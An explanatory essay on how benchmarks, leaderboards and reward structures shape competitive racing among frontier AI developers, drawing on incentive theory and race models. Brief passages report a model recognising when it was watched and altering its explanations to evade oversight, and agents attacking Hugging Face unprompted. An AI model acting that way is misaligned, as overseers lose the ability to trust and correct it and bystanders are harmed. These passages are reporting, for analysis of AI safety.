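# How evaluation metrics and reward structures shape race dynamics in AI development

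## What is measured, what is rewarded, and what is meant by a race

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to move faster, or take less care, because others are competing for the same lead. The term applies mainly to frontier developers, companies that train AI models among the most capable of their day. Those mentioned most often are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini); others include Meta, xAI and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outsiders follow these companies through evaluation metrics, which include any number people use to judge an AI model or its developer, from a test score to revenue. Developers with good numbers gain money, standing and influence. People disagree about how much of the hurry comes from tying rewards to metrics in this way, and whether a different arrangement would bring more caution.

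In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 AI experts rate 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic safeguards, they estimated that this chance would fall to 10% or below, while five other risks would stay above 10%. Saeri and colleagues note that these figures are averaged beliefs, not measured frequencies.

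### Three contests under one name

Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a definition that covers both companies and states. It helps to separate the contest between companies from the one between states, and to add a third between researchers.

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists what people think the race is for: artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, or merely the models that do best on tests. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that the companies seem to see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by holding back, but each gains by pressing on whatever the other does. By his account, neither Anthropic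 nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other.

States, chiefly the United States and China, compete for security and influence. A government that wants its country to stay ahead may well hold back one of its own companies. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban about two weeks later, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

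Researchers compete for priority, the credit for reaching a result first. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and that Google had also produced proofs. Priority is close to all or nothing, since a second proof of the same theorem earns far less credit. Commercial rewards are less lopsided. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were equally capable that same week, and that each company was worth about $1.2 trillion.

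### The measures and their readers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Engineers use both to check whether a change has worked, buyers use them to choose a supplier, and journalists use them to report who is ahead. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used leaderboard, with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. It had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

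A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Analysts and forecasters favour such indices because a single test no longer separates good models once they all score near the top. The best-known index for tracking progress over the years is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, on which Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. As Zvi noted in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched that score but, in the same month, trailed Fable 5.2 by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. That index is also a composite but is calculated differently, so which model leads the race can depend on the choice of index.

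A time horizon expresses capability as a length of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularised the measure, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines its main version as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR first times people on a large set of tasks, then has a model attempt the same ones. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time $t$ rises:

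$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length $t$ at which the chance of success is one half. A four-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. A model with that horizon is expected to fail half of four-hour tasks.

Forecasters and policy staff read this measure for its trend. On METR's original plot, the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and in November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. But some doublings are harder than others. Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore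 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The full title of METR's own report on the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the horizon tracks performance on benchmarks and overstates what models do in real work.

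Investors and boards look at users and revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and by the end of September had more than 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year. Usage and revenue can diverge. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, which anyone may download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, while Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of the spending.

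Governments compare countries. Epoch AI ranks them by where AI chips end up, with Bogaart and colleagues putting the American share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. This ranking measures inputs, so a country could own most of the chips and still use them badly or lack the best model.

Only one kind of measure in common use assesses how careful companies are about safety. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives companies letter grades, which journalists, campaigners and officials read. NDTV reported that seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition, which was still the current one at the start of December, and that the best overall mark was Anthropic's C+. The index appears twice a year, whereas a capability ranking can change with every new model. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई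 तेज* (2026) counted twelve models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November.

### The rewards and their recipients

A reward structure is the set of rules by which people, companies or states gain money, standing, contracts or power for what they achieve. "Reward" here means these gains, not the signal engineers use to train a model.

Staff receive pay, equity and credit. Equity matters most for race dynamics because it ties an engineer's wealth to the value of the company. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, later pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Whatever his motives, the pledge removes one personal reason to want the company to grow quickly. Staff get credit by being named on papers and proofs, and a rival who publishes a week earlier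 can take most of it.

The rewards for companies are revenue, valuation and contracts. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so a model they prefer can raise the company's income within days. Companies can also lose contracts for being cautious. The Pentagon barred Anthropic's technology after disagreements over AI safety, according to NDTV. The law can weaken financial incentives a little, though it leaves Anthropic's directors a good deal of discretion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

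States receive security and prestige. Security is the more concrete reward. The US military has used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to press reports that NDTV cites. Prestige is harder to define, but people readily link it to company rankings. When the French developer Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, treated the company's grade as a reflection on Europe, saying he was very disappointed, especially since Europe had been a leader in AI safety.

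### From a score to a decision

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. This can affect any number that brings rewards. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will keep calls short, and many customers will have to ring again. In AI, there is also a worry that work such as safety testing may lose out simply because it has no prominent score.

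A published score makes developers hurry only if people outside the company notice it and shift their money or esteem in response. Managers also have to see or expect that shift, and then change a release date, a budget or the time they allow for testing. There is less evidence for the later steps.

Anthropic and Google both cite the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS, and the press covers each change in its top spot.

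There is only partial evidence that higher scores bring in more revenue. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so new models matter to sales. But customers move to new versions as old ones are retired, so the share would be high even if nobody read a leaderboard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to rivals' better models, but also mentions customers' complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

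Investors do respond to other kinds of published numbers. Valuations of Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion around the time it disclosed some of its finances. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* places the whole fall within a week, after the disclosure, but Yeni Şafak dates the higher figure to mid-August, which would allow for other causes, such as a general sell-off in technology shares. More relevantly, Martin observed that AI stocks fell in the week in September when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. One week of trading across a whole sector is weak evidence, but a fall is what one would expect if investors penalise slowness.

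Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer, according to Yeni Şafak. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list nearly anything that could go wrong in such passages to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings show that Anthropic's managers have considered that caution could put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but not that anyone cut a test short.

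The last link, from expectation to decision, is mostly assumed. The pace of releases is consistent with it, as is METR's finding, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But better research tools and more chips would also produce both, and Bogaart and colleagues report that additions of new computing capacity double every nine months. To observe the link, an outsider would need a company's internal schedule showing how many days of testing it had planned and how many it kept after a rival's launch.

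Developers have also held models back. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. Rivalry shows openly in one decision, which concerned disclosure rather than speed. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

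Whether measures and rewards really drive the race, and whether better ones could slow it, therefore turns on these questions, in this order:

1. Do developers hurry because visible scores draw effort away from everything else, or because of the prize for winning, meaning what a developer gains by arriving before its rivals, over and above what it gains by arriving at all?
2. Should rewards favour caution or speed?
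3. Does knowing a rival's position make a developer less careful?
4. Do benchmarks change what developers build, or only what they report?
5. Do rewards for arriving first lead developers to take less care?
6. What do governments measure and reward?
7. Do public safety grades change what companies do?
8. Do the limits that a company sets for itself hold under competition?
9. Could one shared measure of capability, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text it has not seen), slow every developer together?
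10. Which of the competing answers does the evidence support?

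## Two explanations of why developers hurry: visible scores and the prize for winning

There are two main explanations of why AI developers hurry. The first is that capability is easy to score and safety is not, so developers win money and esteem for capability and put their effort there. The second is that developers expect to gain a great deal by arriving before their rivals, and scores only record who is ahead. The difference matters for policy because a good public measure of safety should shift effort towards safety if the first explanation is right, but under the second, developers will keep hurrying whatever anyone measures, for as long as the winner stands to take so much.

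### Effort follows the measured task

Economists worked out the logic of the score explanation decades before chatbot rankings existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and argued that a fixed salary would do less damage.

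The model shows when the opponents are right. In a simple version, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into one task and $t_2$ into another, and earns $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ per unit. Effort has a cost $C$, and the important assumption is that this cost depends only on the total, so an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. The worker maximises

$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

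One more unit of effort costs the same on either task. A worker who does some of both must therefore earn the same from the last unit of each:

$$\alpha_1 = C'(t_1 + t_2) = \alpha_2$$

If the two rates differ, the worse-paid task gets nothing.

Suppose the cost of a worker's total effort $T$ is $T^2/2$, so the cost of one more unit is $T$. Each unit of effort on the measured task is worth 3 to the worker. The unmeasured task carries no bonus, but each unit is still worth 1, perhaps in professional pride or avoided accidents. The worker stops at $T = 3$, where the cost of one more unit reaches 3, and spends all of that effort on the measured task, because moving a unit to the unmeasured task would lose 3 and gain 1.

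Now suppose someone finds a good measure of the neglected task, and the employer pays for it at the same rate of 3. Total effort stays at 3, but the worker no longer cares how it is divided, so the employer can ask for the best split. This works only because both tasks pay the same rate. If the neglected task paid 2, it would still get no effort.

An employer without such a measure could instead cut the pay for the measured task from 3 to 1. The worker would again be willing to do both, but total effort would fall from 3 to 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that weak incentives can still be the best option, and that in some cases the best option is a fixed wage. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on any task that competes with it. In AI, the drop in effort would also slow development, which people who want a slowdown would not count as a loss.

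A noisy measure helps less than one might hope, because pay that depends on it depends partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that. In the model, this compensation is $\frac{1}{2}\rho\alpha^2\sigma^2$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of pay, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement error and $\rho$ is the worker's dislike of risk. Doubling the rate of pay therefore quadruples the compensation.

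The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every unit of effort earns as much as the one before. With diminishing returns, the less rewarded task still gets a small share of the effort. Suppose a company has ten researchers, and $n$ of them earn it $3\sqrt{n}$ by working on capability or $\sqrt{n}$ by working on safety. The company earns the most with nine on capability and one on safety. If safety work also earned $3\sqrt{n}$, the best split would be five and five.

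In the AI version of the argument, the developer is the worker, and its customers, investors and admirers together are the employer. The problem is worse in AI because nobody controls how the world rewards developers. A head teacher who sees the bonus doing harm can withdraw it, but nobody can easily weaken the reward for AI capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. AI companies can do this by setting up separate safety teams, but those teams still compete with capability researchers for chips.

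### What developers report

The best evidence of lopsided scoring is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It tabulates the benchmark results that developers published for seven prominent models from 2025. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 on nine benchmarks for responsible AI, which cover bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse, among other things. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks. The two previous editions found the same kind of gap.

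These figures cover what developers publish, so they don't directly measure how much work developers put into safety. Stanford HAI points out that developers test their models for safety internally but rarely disclose the results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. A company could spend heavily on safety and leave every box in the table empty. It would get little public credit for the spending. The explanation based on visible scores depends on this lack of credit, but the table can't show that the company cut its spending as a result.

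Difficulty of measurement explains only some of the gaps. Some properties do resist a universal score, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis. But resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) can be measured more uniformly across models, and developers still vary widely in whether and how they report it. In the worked example, this is a task that someone can measure but that still has a reward of only 1, which better measurement alone would not change.

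Safety scores can also lead developers to neglect whatever is not scored. On the AILuminate benchmark, several frontier models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. A developer rewarded for the ordinary-use rating would have little reason to make its models resist attacks. Stanford HAI also reports recent studies in which improving safety reduced accuracy, so safety work may lower a company's scores on widely followed benchmarks as well as take up staff and chips.

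### The prize for winning

The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, as described above, has no rivals. A lone AI developer rewarded for capability would neglect safety just as badly as one with competitors, even though it would have no reason to worry about coming second. So the score explanation accounts well for misdirected effort but less well for a race.

The prize explanation starts with rivalry and holds that companies are caught in the prisoner's dilemma that Martin describes. Developers would then hurry because of the prize, and benchmarks would only help to settle who won it.

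Standard investment theory predicts that firms will delay when mistakes are costly and irreversible, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason why fear of a catastrophe may not restrain developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A catastrophe would harm every developer, whoever caused it, so that harm cancels out when a developer compares moving first with moving second, leaving the fear of being beaten.

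*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that hold back somewhat because of the danger, and calculates how much. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its chips between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each company chooses one share for capability research and keeps to it.

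More capability research brings an earlier arrival, but with less safety knowledge built up along the way. A catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, destroys the final value of all three companies, whichever of them causes it. Company $n$ maximises

$$U_n = e^{-H}\, e^{-rT_n}\,(B + \Pi p_n)$$

Here $H$ is the hazard accumulated by the whole industry, so $e^{-H}$ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. $T_n$ is the company's arrival date in months, and $r$ is the monthly rate at which it discounts later gains. $B$ is what the company will be worth without the prize, $\Pi$ is the prize, and $p_n$ is the company's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies the company's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the contest sensitivity. Gan uses $\kappa = 0.075$. A company one year ahead of both of its rivals then has a 55% chance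 of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

Let $V$ be the amount by which the accumulated hazard falls if every company delays by one more month. Three considerations determine how large $V$ must be to persuade a company to arrive a month later.

- **Discounting.** Waiting a month costs $r$, or 0.25% of the final value. Under a common rule that sets one research share for every company, this is the only cost, because somebody wins the prize whatever the date. The industry accepts the delay if $V$ is at least 0.25%.
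- **The hazard externality.** This is the part of the risk from a company's speed that falls on others and so does not restrain it. A catastrophe would destroy three companies' stakes, and a company deciding alone counts only its own. It therefore asks for three times as much safety in return for the month, or 0.75%.
- **The contest.** A company that waits alone also becomes less likely to win. This adds $\kappa(N-1)\pi$, where $N$ is the number of companies and $\pi$ is the prize as a share of everything at stake, which Gan sets at one half. With three companies it comes to 7.5%.

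A racing company therefore accepts another month only if

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi \approx 8.3\%$$

That is 33 times what the common rule requires. At the point where the racing companies stop, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73% if all three took one more month, but no company finds its own contribution to that reduction worth the extra month.

The table gives Gan's results for this case and several variations.

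| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
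| Contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Contest twice as sensitive | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The common rule gives research a very small share of the chips, but the takeoff still finishes in under six years because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a lot of chips. The rule maximises only the companies' joint payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else.

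Delay is useful only because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing in that time, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule.

### How much of the gap the contest explains

The probability of catastrophe is 75% when developers race and 6% when they follow the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If speed earned no prize, the probability would fall from 75% to 12%. Competition for the prize therefore appears to account for 63 of the 69 points, or 91%.

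Removing the hazard externality first gives a different answer. Each company then counts in full the hazard that its own research adds, but still competes for the prize. Research falls to 3.1% and the probability of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest next lowers that probability from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the full gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts only one third of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to that danger. There is no unique way to divide a product between its factors, so Gan averages the two orders.

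The gap between racing and the common rule also depends on the assumed danger at full speed. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan runs the model at 25% instead, the gap shrinks to 21 points.

| Share of the gap due to the contest | 75% danger at full speed | 25% danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
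| Removing the contest after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, the externality explains more of the gap than the contest on average. The contest therefore explains over nine tenths of the gap only when the probability of catastrophe is high and the two factors are removed in one particular order.

### Safety effort, publication and restraint

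The score explanation suggests that companies would do more safety work if someone rewarded it properly. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 53.6%, but under a common rule the same safety share gives 4.1%. Part of the difference arises because companies respond to the extra safety by going faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% and leaving no chips for customers. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which audits safety but does not limit speed, not to slow the race.

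Open publication does much better, at least in its ideal form. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because a company that advanced the frontier would bring its own arrival closer and increase its own danger in the same proportion. It would therefore strike the same balance between the two as it would under a common rule, and total research would settle at the coordinated pace.

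Real publication falls short of this. A delay before release restores part of the head start, companies can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Publishing research also differs from publishing scores, because a leaderboard shows a company how far behind it is without helping it catch up. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence is what one would expect from a company that still values its lead.

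Restraint by one company achieves much less than coordination. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the coordinated 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if all three companies followed it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model a race in which firms divide resources between speed and safety, but are more hopeful about restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on $\Pi/B$, the size of the prize relative to what a company has without it. Rivals slow down if this ratio is greater than $N(N-2)$,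 where $N$ is the number of companies, and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is zero with two companies, so the rival always slows down, and it rises to three with three companies and eight with four. In Gan's main case the ratio is exactly at the threshold, so the others don't respond when one company slows down slightly.

### The number of competitors

The number of developers matters a good deal if they hurry to win the prize, but little if they hurry because they are rewarded for benchmark scores. In the second case, a single developer would neglect safety about as much as each of ten would.

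In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

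In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting chips could therefore make the outcome less safe when there are few firms.

In Gan's model, by contrast, each added company brings its own chips. The share going to capability research rises from 11% with two companies to 50% with three and 95% with four. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new frontier adds its own hazard instead, individual companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

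Two models with different assumptions agree about the direction, which gives some support to the prize explanation. But both assume that arriving first is valuable, so their agreement cannot show that it is.

### A fitted prize

Gan's paper is a preprint, and it describes its own numbers as an illustrative scenario. The most serious difficulty is how $\kappa$ gets its value. Gan does not estimate it from markets. The calibration assumes that racing companies put 50% of their chips into capability research, works out $V$ at that share, and then chooses the contest sensitivity that makes the two agree:

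$$\kappa\pi = \frac{V - Nr}{N-1} = \frac{8.25\% - 0.75\%}{2} = 3.75\%$$

In the model, the contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the externality do not explain. Gan acknowledges this and notes that changing the size of the prize and refitting the model cannot test the result. Any other reason companies put half their chips into research, such as ambition or a wish to please a government, would show up in the model as a sensitive contest.

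Optimism about the danger could also explain why companies hurry. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. In the model, if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the externality alone would push companies past 50%, even without a contest. Gan replies that the model's figure is conditional on a full-speed takeoff and so should be higher than a general estimate. That may be right, but companies act on the danger their managers believe in, and managers who believe it is small will hurry even without a prize for coming first.

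The model also omits revenue earned before anyone wins. In the racing case, nearly half of the chips go to serving customers, but this adds nothing to a company's payoff. A company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from recent models, has a reason to keep improving them even without a final prize.

Scores do not appear in Gan's model either. They fit most naturally into $\kappa$, which sets how much a head start improves the odds of winning. If a leaderboard lets customers and investors see at once who is ahead, a one-month lead should bring in more business than it would in a market where nobody could tell. The effect could be large, since doubling $\kappa$ raises capability research from 50% to 95% and halving $\kappa$ lowers it to 8%. On this view the two explanations are compatible, because the prize gives companies a reason to race and visible scores make a small lead more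 valuable.

Scores could also have the opposite effect, by making it harder for an early leader to keep its customers. Gan gives customers' ability to switch to a later model as an example of why $\kappa$ might be moderate. A reliable leaderboard makes it easier for them to see when switching is worthwhile. The co-chairs of the AI Index, at Stanford HAI, describe leading models as nearly indistinguishable, which fits a market where leads do not last. So the effect of visible scores on the race depends on whether buyers use them mainly to pick an early winner and stay, or to keep switching to whichever model is best.

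## Two views of what to reward: caution and speed

Buyers who switch models whenever a better one appears could, in principle, switch to a safer one. Some people want to change how the industry measures and rewards companies so that careful ones win customers, staff and official approval. Others think that companies should be rewarded for speed and that the market already punishes carelessness. The two views overlap, and several of the people below hold parts of both.

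### A race to the top

In a race to the bottom, each company takes less care because its rivals have done so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the same pressure can also lead companies to take more care, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, some people take jobs there partly because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Rivals can also copy any safety technique that Anthropic publishes.

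Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread in this way, and a company can be interested in a practice without paying for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the mechanism but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could mislead rivals about what recruits want.

Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, and especially because Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still influence the others.

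### Competing on safety benchmarks

In *Race to the Top*, Duan proposes using benchmarks for the same purpose. Researchers already compete for the best scores on capability tests, which bring them publications and prestige. Duan would give them tests of properties such as honesty or power-seeking, so that the same ambition leads to safer models. The tests could also attract researchers in China, whom other safety efforts might not reach, and give auditors and regulators something definite to check.

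She doesn't expect developers to supply good tests unprompted. A company that cared only about revenue and prestige would prefer a vague test or none at all, because a widely accepted test could force it to spend more on safety than it wanted. Even a company that also cared about safety would hesitate to promote a test that made its models look bad. The nearly empty safety table that Stanford HAI compiled is consistent with this, but there are other possible explanations.

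A safety benchmark can also fail in a way that a capability benchmark usually doesn't, because a model under pressure to pass an honesty test may become either more honest or better at hiding its dishonesty. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, give some reason for concern. On one internal benchmark, the share of misaligned outcomes (roughly, cases where a model does something its users or developers didn't intend) fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and in tests of whether it could evade oversight, it began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations in response. The lower figure may still reflect a real improvement, but an outsider who saw only that number would be too confident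 in it.

Duan accepts that some safety benchmarks will be bad but still prefers them to none, because critics can find the faults in a specific test and propose a better one. That is harder to do with a company's general claim to follow best practice. She also advises against putting the word "safety" in a benchmark's name, since a narrow test of honesty should not reassure anyone about other aspects of safety.

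### When rivals would cooperate

Even with good tests, a company that takes more care may lose ground to one that takes less. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examine what would make cooperation between AI companies more likely. They ask why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, generally don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs.

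These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Many of the people a model could harm are not its customers. Courts can make a company pay only what it has, so a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost far more.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, where "cooperating" means keeping up an acceptable level of care. All five fit into one comparison. Suppose a company believes that its rival will take care with probability $p$. Let $a$ be the company's payoff if both take care, $b$ if it alone does, $c$ if only the rival does, and $d$ if neither does. The company should take care if

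$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

High trust means a high $p$. A large shared upside raises $a$, and low exposure keeps $b$ from being too low, so a careful company does not lose everything when its rival cheats. A low advantage from cheating reduces $c$, and a large shared downside reduces $d$. Trust helps much less when the other terms are unfavorable. If $c$ is greater than $a$, even a company that is certain its rival will take care gains by cutting corners.

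To improve these odds, Askell and colleagues recommend correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios, in which arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. In many industries late entrants do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If the same is true of AI, speed is worth less and cooperation is easier.

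### Amodei's call to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that spending on safety was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over computers across the internet.

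His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves.
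3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The plan matches Askell and colleagues' conditions fairly well. Evaluators would give each company more reason to trust the others, and enforceable limits would reduce what a company could gain by not cooperating. Amodei later added an outline for legislation.

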